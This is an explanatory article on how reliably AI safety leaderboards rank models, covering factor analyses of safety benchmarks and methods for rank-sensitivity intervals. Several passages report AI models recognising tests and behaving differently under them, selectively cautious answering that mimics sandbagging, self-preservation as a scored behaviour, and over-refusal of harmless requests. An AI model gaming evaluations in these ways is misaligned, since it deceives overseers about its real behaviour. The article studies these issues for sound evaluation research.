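Here aᵢ depends on how easy the benchmark is and bᵢ on how strongly it responds to the trait. Benchmarks that share a cause should correlate, and their errors should partly cancel in an average. If the average correlation between benchmarks is r, the share of variation in the average of m benchmarks that comes from the trait is

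reliability = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the benchmarks all measure one property and the average correlation between them is 0.5, a score combining five benchmarks has a reliability of 0.83 and a score combining four has 0.80, so dropping one should make the ranking only slightly less reliable. If two models still swap places, one of the two orders must be wrong, because only one of the models can have more of the property.

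If the combined score defines safety, there is no hidden quantity for it to estimate. Model B is safer under a definition that includes honesty and model A is safer under one that doesn't, so both rankings are correct. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The benchmarks also don't need to agree with each other, just as a price index can include rent and bread even if their prices don't rise together.

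The two readings lead to different advice. A compiler who thinks the benchmarks measure one trait has a reason to drop G, the agent benchmark that disagrees with the others, and can estimate A's missing honesty score from its other results. A compiler who is using the benchmarks to define safety should keep G if agents matter, and can't infer A's honesty from its refusals. Kaiyom and colleagues chose their five benchmarks to cover distinct risks, which fits the second reading, but people who see a model at the top of a leaderboard usually conclude that it has more of a single property called safety.

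That conclusion is partly empirical, so researchers can test it. If one trait causes all the scores, models that do well on one benchmark should mostly do well on the rest.

### Evidence for a single factor

The best evidence for a single underlying trait comes from the company behind the Alignment Leaderboard. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of which apply pressure over several turns, and scored them on the leaderboard's 37 behaviours. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. If the behaviours were unrelated, only about half would be.

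They then used principal components analysis. The first component captured 60.2% of the variation between models and the second 7.8%. Only the first was larger than random data of the same shape would typically produce. Petrova and Burden compare this first component to *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

This is a substantial result, but the sample is small for 37 behaviours. In random data of the same size, the first component can account for 14% of the variation, so the test could easily have missed a second trait of modest size. The models' average marks also vary widely, from 2.92 out of 5 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A factor that separates those two may not help much in choosing between models ranked sixth and seventh.

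The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may also have made the behaviours look more alike than they are. In a check on 50 scenarios, its marks correlated at 0.84 with the average marks from people, but their agreement on which faults a model had committed was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Petrova and Burden suggest the criteria may have been ambiguous. Another explanation is that the judge partly marks on general impression, which would push all 37 of a model's scores in the same direction.

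Even if the factor is real, its cause is unclear. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours. A company that spends heavily on honesty probably also spends heavily on resisting jailbreaks. The scores would then rise together without any common underlying trait, and a high rank would be a poor guide to behaviours the company hadn't worked on.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the general factor (its loading was −0.11). Petrova and Burden think this may reflect a tension between pursuing goals persistently and accepting shutdown. But with 24 models, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours.

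### Evidence for several factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a different answer in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using benchmarks that other teams had written. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks and used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then looked for common factors in the estimates for the 134 models with complete results.

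A single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability and fitted the data badly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

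OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so its scores correlated negatively with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refused harmful requests more often usually refused harmless ones more often too.

The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding of "at least two" factors robust. When they analysed all the questions together, adding a second dimension improved predictions for unseen models more than twice as much as adding a third.

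The contextual harm factor may also reflect a shared scoring method. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in a reply, to decide whether a response is safe. They may agree partly because they make the same scoring mistakes. The paper describes the factor names as summaries of patterns in the data, not necessarily validated traits.

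Even if several benchmarks measure one trait, a safety ranking shouldn't necessarily reward it. For example, the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. It rises to 0.78 if OR-Bench-Hard is reversed so that answering harmless requests counts against a model. The three benchmarks then measure strictness very well, but a safety ranking based on them would reward models for being unhelpful.

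### Several traits inside one benchmark

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) model a separate trait for each of six safety benchmarks rather than assuming a common one. They consider it ill-posed to validate one safety benchmark against another, because the benchmarks target different harms. Their method can still distinguish models on a saturated benchmark. On one set of red-team attacks, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates are useful only if the benchmark itself measures a single trait.

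HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks, apparently doesn't measure a single property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models from the leaderboard that Kaiyom and colleagues built. Four of the leaderboard's five benchmarks could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three of those were saturated. The fourth was HarmBench, in a version with 400 requests.

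The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and tested how well different statistical models predicted them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. Always giving even odds would score 0.693. The best model with one trait scored 0.322. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text did clearly better, scoring 0.258.

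Copyright requests differed from the rest. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it, which has little to do with whether it recognises a dangerous request. A quarter of the HarmBench requests are about copyright, so a model can look better at refusing because it has memorised less. Leaving out the copyright requests reduced the advantage of modelling more than one trait but didn't remove it.

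Combining different kinds of request in one score can also distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 requests. Matching them separately on each of the three kinds of request reduced this to one. Most of the differences may therefore have come from averaging, though the team cautions that some could be real.

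### How much of a score belongs to the model

Another way to test whether the benchmarks measure one property is to split the variation in a table of scores into three parts. The first comes from differences between models' averages, and the second from differences in benchmark difficulty. The third is interaction, meaning that a model does better or worse on a benchmark than its average and the benchmark's difficulty would predict. If each model has only one score per benchmark, the interaction part also includes random error. In the invented example, models account for about 2% of the variation, benchmarks for 41% and interaction for 57%.

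These figures lead to a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how well a ranking on one set of benchmarks would carry over to another set of the same kind. *AI Cartography* (2026) defines it as true variance divided by the sum of true and error variance. For an average of m benchmarks, with the choice of benchmarks as the only source of error, this becomes

coefficient = V(models) / (V(models) + V(interaction) / m)

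The formula doesn't include the benchmarks' difficulty, because a harder benchmark lowers every model's score without changing their order. In the example, the coefficient is 7.0 / (7.0 + 203.9/5), or 0.15, and it rises to 0.65 if the compilers drop the agent benchmark G. This is a large improvement on the trait reading, but on the definition reading the compilers have made the ranking look more reliable by discarding their only evidence about agents. The formula can't be used to decide between the two readings, because calling the shared part "true" already assumes the trait reading.

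Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated this coefficient for six real models. Gringras tested the models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, both without a scaffold and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold is a program around a model that, for example, splits up a task or has a second copy of the model check the answer. The experiment produced 60,112 scored responses.

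The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Much of the larger figure probably reflects differences in difficulty, so it is weak evidence that rankings depend on the benchmark. Without a scaffold, models gave acceptable answers to 83.5% of the truthfulness questions and only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

The coefficient is more relevant, and Gringras estimates it at 0.251. If this estimate is right, only a quarter of the variation in models' average scores would carry over to similar benchmarks. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very good. Such a wide interval is unsurprising with six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes that one combined score isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a model, which seems right, but the study doesn't show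 that combined scores fail to generalise.

### Whether the studies disagree

The reliability formula puts the three studies on roughly the same scale. A coefficient of 0.251 for four benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.08 between them.

| Study | What it compared | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 37 behaviours, all marked by the same judge | 24 | 0.54 |
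| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 8 benchmarks with several scoring methods | 134 | 0.10 |
| Gringras | 4 benchmarks | 6 | 0.08 (implied) |

The interval that Gringras reports corresponds to an average correlation between 0 and about 0.64. That range includes both of the other results, 0.54 and 0.10, so the main contrast is between those two.

Much of this contrast seems to come from the choice of tests. Five of the benchmarks in the Fonseca Rivera study concern harm, and their average correlation with one another is 0.57. The correlation between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer is 0.52. Tests of the same kind therefore correlate about as strongly as Petrova and Burden's behaviours do, and the overall average is low because the suite also includes tests of truthfulness and over-refusal.

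Petrova and Burden have no separate category for answering harmless requests. Their judge gives top marks to replies that are both appropriate and helpful, so a single mark combines the two sides of the trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measure those sides separately and find that models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Both results could be right, since some models may behave better under pressure in general while strictness varies separately. Running both sets of tests on the same models with several judges would be a good way to check.

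For now, the trait reading seems reasonable for a list of similar tests, such as several benchmarks of refusing harmful requests. Dropping one of those mostly makes the ranking less precise. The trait reading is much harder to defend for a list that mixes refusal, over-refusal, honesty and agent tasks, as many safety leaderboards do. The agent benchmarks with a W of 0.10, discussed earlier, don't seem to share a trait even among themselves. When A overtakes B because the compilers dropped the honesty test, it is mostly because the ranking now measures something different.

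### Overlap with general capability

Even if the benchmarks share a common factor, that factor might not be safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues argued that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so developers could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. Petrova and Burden cite TruthfulQA as an example from that study. They add that the study found the opposite pattern for MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games.

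Their own general factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined ranking of general ability described earlier. Squaring this gives an overlap of about 52%, but only 19 models had scores on both, so the overlap could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%. If capability affected the behaviours only through the general factor, removing capability's influence would reduce the average correlation between the behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.33, but not eliminate it.

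Whether honesty correlates with general capability depends on the benchmark. Petrova and Burden cite the MASK paper's finding that its honesty scores don't correlate with general capability. TruthfulQA scores do, probably because a model has to know that a common belief is false to avoid repeating it. The truthfulness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found rests partly on TruthfulQA, so it may partly measure knowledge.

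A safety score that overlaps with capability can still be useful. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a user is manipulating it, and a buyer benefits from that whatever the cause. But buyers often choose between models of similar capability. The part of the ranking that reflects capability doesn't help them make that choice, and differences in the rest of the ranking are smaller and harder to measure.

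### From a higher rank to a safer model

Suppose a company chooses B because it ranks above A, expecting B to be safer with its customers. That conclusion relies on several premises:

1. B's lead on the listed benchmarks is not due to chance.
2. Each benchmark reflects the behaviour that its name suggests.
3. The list covers the harms that matter to the company, or the benchmarks share a trait that extends to harms outside the list.
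4. The company will use the same model as the testers did, in a similar set-up.
5. The models behave in use as they do in tests, or differ from their test behaviour by similar amounts.

Even if B's lead on the tests exceeds the margins of error discussed earlier, the tests may not reflect the behaviour they are named for, because most benchmarks measure a stand-in for harm. A refusal rate stands in for how much harmful text users receive, which stands in for the damage they do with it. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. A ranking only has to put the models in the right order, so it doesn't need scores that are proportional to harm. But the order can still be wrong if part of the score measures something else, as with copyright in HarmBench.

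The benchmarks' coverage of risks also seems weak. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed jailbreak prompts. Another 33 explore anticipated risks that researchers don't yet fully understand, often by searching for new forms of attack. Only seven go beyond known and anticipated risks. Only 72 of the 210 explicitly state which risks they leave out.

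A shared trait would make these gaps less worrying, because good results on known risks would be evidence about unknown ones. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score might predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which existing tests weren't enough. During limited internal use of a model that works on tasks for long periods, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

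OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents static tests as a way to measure known risks. OpenAI also monitors models during training and deployment, and runs adversarial audits to look for bad behaviour. Most public leaderboards use only static tests, so they lack the methods best suited to finding unexpected problems.

The test set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. Gringras tested five models on all four benchmarks, and Llama 4 Maverick came last without a scaffold, with 67.0%. Inside a scaffold that splits each question into smaller tasks, it came second with 67.9%, because the others fell by 6 to 16 points. Its conduct may not have improved relative to theirs, because the scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing on the smaller tasks, which changed what the test measured. In a smaller experiment on the same sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2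 scored highest when models chose from a list of answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when they answered in their own words, as they will for most companies' customers.

The model behind a name can also change after testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-ran TruthfulQA on one online service after two months and got different results on 33.6% of the questions. They had expected ordinary variation to change about 2%. A company relying on an old ranking might be using a version of the model that has not been ranked.

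### Models that recognise a test

The last premise, that models behave in use as they do in tests, is hard to check because models can often tell when someone is testing them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model may behave better during a test than in use, which would make its score too high.

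*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests with the same models in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a test partly because it has misunderstood the test's purpose.

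This is good news about the absolute level of safety, at least for these models and tasks, but not for rankings. The order would not change if every model did 10 points worse in tests than in use, but Hsu and Arnesen found that the gap varied and was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. In the invented example, A would overtake B if A's honesty in use were more than 23 points above its test score and B's were the same in both.

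Awareness also varies between models from the same company. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider can't correct a comparison of the two models for awareness.

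Leaderboard operators can detect some of this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on certain ones. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as a model passing hard questions and failing easy ones. With a false alarm rate of 10%, this method detected at least 80% of the cases in which a model was cautious only on certain questions. It detected 35% of the cases in which a model was cautious on every question, because such a model's results look much like those of an ordinary strict model. Comparing the results with earlier ability estimates for the same model raised detection to at least 94% in both situations.

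These models were following instructions, and a model trained to hide the change might be much harder to catch. Still, a leaderboard that stores models' answers to each question could run the pattern check without new tests and flag a suspicious score before including it in a ranking.

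## How a source-sensitivity interval is estimated

A source-sensitivity interval is the range of ranks a model takes when the list of benchmarks changes and everything else stays the same. A leaderboard could show it beside the rank, as in "A: 2nd (1st to 3rd)". The leaderboard's compilers can calculate it from scores they already have. The hard parts are deciding which changes to the list to allow and interpreting the resulting range.

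### The definition

For any set S of benchmarks and a fixed combining rule, a model's rank is

rank of x on S = 1 + number of models with a better combined score than x on S

The compilers publish the ranks for their full list of K benchmarks. They then choose a family of alternative lists, recompute the ranks on each one, and report the extremes:

interval for x = [best rank of x in the family, worst rank of x in the family]

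When a benchmark is removed, the models, their scores, the judges and the rescaling method all stay fixed, but the removed benchmark's weight must be redistributed. In a plain average, it spreads evenly over the remaining benchmarks. On a leaderboard that weights domains equally, it could instead go to the other benchmarks in the same domain, and the compilers should say which they chose.

The interval depends most on the choice of family. If the family contains every list that can be made from the example's five benchmarks, including lists of one, then A and D both range from first to fourth. B ranges from first to third and C from second to fourth, and these ranges are narrower only because B beats C on every benchmark. Intervals this wide are useless to a buyer. A sensible family contains only lists that a reasonable compiler might have published, and deciding which lists qualify is a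 matter of judgement.

### Dropping one or two benchmarks

The simplest family is leave-one-out, which removes each benchmark in turn. Here are the averages in the example:

| Benchmark removed | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 71.3 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 58.8 | B, A, C, D |
| J | 73.5 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 71.3 | B, C, A, D |
| G | 78.5 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 61.3 | B, C, A, D |
| H | 77.3 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 63.8 | B, A, C, D |
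| T | 83.5 | 81.8 | 73.8 | 70.0 | A, B, C, D |

A's interval is 1 to 3, B's is 1 to 2, C's is 2 to 3, and D is always fourth. The table is more informative than the intervals because it shows that A ranks first only when the honesty test is removed. A buyer who cares about honesty can ignore that case. A leaderboard without room for the table could still list the benchmarks whose removal produces each model's best and worst rank.

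Dropping two benchmarks at a time gives ten rankings. A comes first in three of them, all without T. B stays first when the compilers drop both T and J, because this removes A's biggest advantage as well as its biggest weakness. D overtakes C when they drop T with either H or J, so C's interval widens to ranks 2–4 and D's to ranks 3–4.

The number of combinations grows quickly with longer lists. There are 780 ways to drop two benchmarks from 40, which a computer can easily work through, but about 848 million ways to drop ten. To drop ten, compilers would have to recompute the ranking on a random sample of perhaps a few thousand shorter lists and report the range that covers most of the results.

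### Why long lists look stable

Leave-one-out is much less demanding on a long list than on a short one. Removing benchmark j changes a model's average as follows:

new mean = old mean + (old mean − score on j) / (K − 1)

In the example, K is 5, and dropping T raises A's average by (76.8 − 50)/4, or 6.7 points. With 40 benchmarks, dropping a score 40 points below the mean would raise the average by 40/39, or about one point.

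If B leads A by an average of g points over K benchmarks, its total lead is K × g, and removing one benchmark reverses the order only if B's lead on that benchmark is larger than K × g. In the example, K × g is 23, and B leads by 30 on T and by 20 on H, so only removing T reverses the order. On a scale from 0 to 100, no model can lead by more than 100 points on one benchmark, so with 40 benchmarks, leave-one-out can't reverse an average lead above 2.5 points. With 57, the number of safety datasets that Li and colleagues collected, the limit would be about 1.8 points in a plain average.

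This is reassuring only if the benchmarks are all different, and long lists often contain many versions of the same test. Suppose the compilers of the example add seven more versions of each benchmark, and every model scores the same on all eight versions. The list now has 40 benchmarks, but the averages are unchanged. Leave-one-out gives B, A, C, D every time, so each model's interval is a single rank. Yet if the compilers had left out honesty as a subject, all eight versions of T would have been excluded and A would have come first, as before.

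Dropping whole groups of related benchmarks fixes this. On the list of 40, removing one group of eight at a time restores A's interval of 1 to 3. The groups can come from subject labels or statistics, such as the three clusters that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found among eight safety benchmarks. One of those clusters contains half the benchmarks, so dropping it would be a severe test.

The result also depends on how the benchmarks are grouped. If R and J form one group in the original example, dropping both leaves A tied with D for third place. If the group also includes H, because it too is about refusal, dropping all three leaves only G and T, and A comes last. Compilers will rarely be sure which grouping is right, so they could reasonably publish the interval for two or three plausible ones.

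### Resampling the list

Compilers can bootstrap the list of benchmarks instead of dropping some of them. They draw a new list at random from the old one, putting each benchmark back after drawing it, so some benchmarks appear twice or more and others don't appear at all. The bootstrap is a standard way of estimating how much a result would vary between samples.

With five benchmarks there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough to check them all. A has a higher average than B in 903 of them (28.9%), and they tie in 15. A benchmark's weight in a draw is the number of times it appears, and the result depends heavily on how often T appears. When T doesn't appear, A leads B in 62% of those draws. When T appears once, A leads in 21%, and when it appears twice or more, A never leads.

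The table gives the share of draws in which each model takes each rank. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this layout a rank probability matrix and uses it when resampling the tasks within a single benchmark. The table follows that paper in dividing tied ranks equally between the tied models. The last column leaves out the most extreme 10% of draws at each end.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 80% range |
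|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.5% | 26.8% | 41.1% | 3.5% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 69.3% | 28.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| C | 0% | 38.8% | 43.3% | 18.0% | 2 to 4 |
| D | 2.1% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 78.5% | 3 to 4 |

Model A ranks second on the published list, but its most common rank across the draws is third. It tends to come first or third, depending on whether a draw contains more refusal benchmarks or more honesty benchmarks. The 80% ranges are the same as the ranges from dropping two benchmarks, as expected, since a draw contains only 3.4 different benchmarks on average.

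Resampling has the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out. On the list of 40, drawing 40 benchmarks one by one puts A ahead of B in only about 5% of draws, while drawing five groups of eight gives 28.9% again. Models also need to be drawn in groups, since those from one company tend to behave alike. *Safety, or Just Capability?* resampled whole developers when it correlated 19 models' scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, with their resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72, but its 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

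### Random weights

A less drastic method keeps every benchmark and varies the weights. It usually draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive weights that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how far the weights vary. When α is 1 for every benchmark, all possible sets of weights are equally likely, and A ranks above B in 28.1% of draws in the example. Resampling gives a similar result because it also assigns random weights, but in steps of 20%.

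When α is 10, the weights stay closer to equal, typically between 14% and 26%, and A leads B only about 3% of the time. B's lead can therefore look fragile or very safe depending on α, which has no obviously correct value. It would be better to base α on real disagreement, for example by asking several experts to set weights and choosing the α that makes the random weights vary about as much as theirs. Random weights are suitable when people disagree about how much honesty should count, but dropping T is more direct when they disagree about whether to include honesty.

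### Varying several choices at once

People who build country rankings have used a broader version of this exercise since the early 2000s. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) apply it to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators*. In the uncertainty analysis, they treat the compilers' choices as uncertain inputs, recompute the index for many combinations, and look at the spread of each country's rank. The sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of that spread comes from each choice.

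In the example, the compilers might be unsure both which benchmark to leave out, if any, and whether to rescale. A's rank in the 12 combinations is:

| Scores | None removed | R | J | G | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Min-max | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The share of the variation that comes from one choice on its own is

first-order index = variance of the average rank for each option / variance of all the ranks

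A's average ranks across the two scales are 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 2 and 1.5 for the six choices of removed benchmark. These averages have a variance of 0.306, compared with 0.389 for all 12 ranks, so the choice of removed benchmark explains 79% of the variation. The choice of scale explains 7%. The remaining 14% is interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other. For example, removing T puts A first only on plain scores.

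These shares help compilers decide which choices to debate. Here the list of benchmarks deserves much more of their attention than the scale. The shares depend on which options the compilers include, though, and adding a third, more unusual way of rescaling could make scale look more important. The range from such an analysis is also broader than a source-sensitivity interval, because it reflects other changes as well as changes to the list. A leaderboard that publishes this range should also give the range for the list alone.

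### When the range is a confidence interval

Leave-one-out ranges require no assumptions about probability. They show how the ranking changes across specific lists of benchmarks, and anyone with the scores can check them. They don't show how the ranking would change with benchmarks that nobody has run.

A confidence interval is a stronger claim than a source-sensitivity interval. It estimates a true rank, and intervals computed the same way should contain that rank in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. When the choice of benchmarks is what varies, the true rank would be a model's rank on its average across some larger population of benchmarks. Resampling can estimate that rank only if the included benchmarks resemble a random sample from that population.

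*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) argues for treating the choice of language tasks as a source of sampling error, as if the compilers had drawn one benchmark suite from all those they could have built. In one example, six versions of language models look for names of people and places in 61 datasets covering 51 languages. The ranks never changed when the researchers varied only the training runs and test examples. When they also resampled the datasets, one model came third in 54% of draws and another in 44%.

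With all 61 datasets, 13 of the 15 gaps between pairs of models were larger than two standard errors, but only eight were with ten datasets drawn at random. This is discouraging for safety leaderboards, which often have fewer than ten sources, although languages may differ from one another more or less than safety tests do.

The interval depends heavily on what is counted as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, using 57 academic subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. If every combination of subject, question and wording is an observation, there are 570,000 observations and the models are easy to tell apart. If each subject is one observation, there are only 57, and three models could each plausibly be fourth. The average gap between any two models is the same in both calculations.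 Treating each combination as an observation supports a claim about these exact questions and wordings, but a claim about new subjects requires treating each subject as one.

B leads A by an average of 4.6 points across the five benchmarks in the example. If we treat those benchmarks as a sample, the lead has a standard error of 9.0 and a 95% confidence interval from −20.4 to 29.6. On this view, the example gives almost no evidence about which model would be safer on the average benchmark, even though B ranks first in four of the five leave-one-out rankings.

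### Whether benchmarks are a random sample

It isn't clear what population the safety benchmarks are drawn from. One candidate is all existing safety benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 of them, released between 2018 and 2026, and Yu and colleagues reviewed 210. If someone compiling a ranking drew five at random from such a catalogue, the confidence interval would be valid for the catalogue's average, but few people would want that average. Solanke finds that the benchmarks define and measure safety in fragmented ways, and researchers build them where data and interest exist, which may not be where the harm is. The average would also give a subject with 30 benchmarks 30 times the weight of a subject with one.

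The other candidate population is all the situations in which a model might do harm. This is closer to what buyers care about, but nobody has a list of those situations, so nobody can check whether the existing benchmarks represent them.

Compilers also don't choose at random. They usually try to cover different risks, so resampling can be too pessimistic. Five of the 3,125 draws in the example repeat a single benchmark five times, and many more leave out both honesty and agent tasks, though no careful compiler would publish such lists. Overlapping benchmarks make resampling too optimistic, because 40 benchmarks that cover five subjects carry much less information than 40 independent ones. Capability tests have this problem too. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that test items were related in ways the usual scoring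 doesn't account for, and that the benchmarks were more closely related than current reporting practice assumes.

Because there are errors in both directions, a resampled interval could be too wide or too narrow, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. The random-sample assumption seems most reasonable for a list of similar tests, such as many sets of harmful requests written by different teams, and weakest for a short list designed to cover one example of each risk.

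It is safest to treat the output of resampling as a sensitivity range unless there is a good case for the stronger claim. evaluma's *Rank Sensitivity*, a tutorial for a software package that compares rankings made under two test conditions, takes this approach when measuring how well the two rankings agree. It resamples the datasets 1,000 times and describes the result as sensitivity to the benchmark's composition, although, somewhat confusingly, it still calls the range a confidence interval. The software warns that the range may be unreliable with fewer than five datasets. The invented example and HELM Safety both have just enough datasets to avoid the warning.

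### Confidence intervals for ranks

Even with a proper random sample, the bootstrap can give intervals for ranks that are too narrow. Suppose ten models are exactly equal. Any of them could rank anywhere from first to tenth, so a correct interval for each should cover all ten ranks. But in any one sample some models lead by luck, and because the bootstrap draws from that sample, those leads partly carry over into the new draws. A lucky model will seldom come last in them, so its interval will stop short of tenth place.

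Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, for example 268 out of 500. Smaller draws are noisier, so lucky leads in the original sample matter less by comparison. A list of five or six benchmarks is too small for this method.

Another approach is to test the differences between models directly. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, rank places in the United States by how well children from poor families do as adults. In their small example, Trenton is third of five on the estimates. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between Trenton and each of the other four places, making the intervals wide enough to hold for all four at once. One place is clearly above Trenton and one is clearly below it, while the other two could be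 on either side. Trenton's rank is therefore between 2 and 4. In general:

- best possible rank = 1 + number of rivals that are clearly better
- worst possible rank = number of competitors − number of rivals that are clearly worse

A marginal interval has a 95% chance of being right for one model, while simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of all being right together. A buyer who already has one model in mind needs only the marginal interval. A leaderboard that prints intervals for every model should arguably use simultaneous ones, which are at least as wide.

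In their real data, the intervals stayed fairly narrow for countries at the top and bottom of the PISA school tests and for the 50 most populous areas in the mobility data. When they included every area, the mobility ranking was much less informative.

This method is very conservative with only five benchmarks. B beats C on all five, and a t-test puts the chance of an average lead this consistent at 1.6% if there were really no difference between them, which would normally count as significant. But the method tests whether each model is better or worse than each of its three rivals, so a standard correction for six tests lowers the threshold to 0.8%, and B's lead misses it. No other pair comes closer, so every model's marginal interval is 1 to 4. Although D came last in every leave-one-out ranking, the test cannot rule out that it would be the safest of the four across a larger population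 of benchmarks.

### Predicting the rank on a new benchmark

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) estimates how a model would rank on one new benchmark, which is a slightly different question. The method has two levels. The paper calls each benchmark or dataset a task.

The first step calculates a confidence interval for each model's rank on each task. It compares every pair of models on the same questions, corrects for the number of comparisons, and counts how many other models are clearly better or worse, much as Mogstad and colleagues do. On abstract algebra in MMLU, for example, the test can't tell any of the 15 models apart.

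They then combine the intervals using conformal prediction, a way of setting a range for a new case from past cases. For each model they sort the lower ends of its N task intervals from smallest to largest, and do the same with the upper ends. They choose an error rate α and take these positions in the sorted lists:

- lower end: position (N + 1) × α/2, rounded down
- upper end: position (N + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up

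If the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the range contains the model's true rank on that task with probability at least 1 − α − β, where β is the error rate of the task intervals.

Treating the example's scores as exact, so that β is zero, makes the reasoning easier to follow. A ranks 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on the five benchmarks. If A's ranks on these and a sixth benchmark of the same kind are sorted from best to worst, the new rank is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. The chance that it is better than all five others is therefore at most 1/6, as is the chance that it is worse than all five. So the range from 1 to 3 has at least a 4/6 chance, or 67%, of containing A's rank on the new benchmark. The same method gives ranges of 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 4 for C and 1 to 4 for D.

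D's range shows the difference between the two questions most clearly. Its combined rank stays fourth whichever benchmark the compilers drop, but it could easily come first on a new benchmark, since it already came first on G. A buyer with one specific use in mind may care more about how D could rank on a new benchmark.

With five benchmarks, the strongest possible guarantee is 67%, unless the range covers every rank. If the task intervals have a 5% error rate, that limit falls to 62%. A 90% guarantee at the same error rate would require at least 39 benchmarks, far more than most safety leaderboards have.

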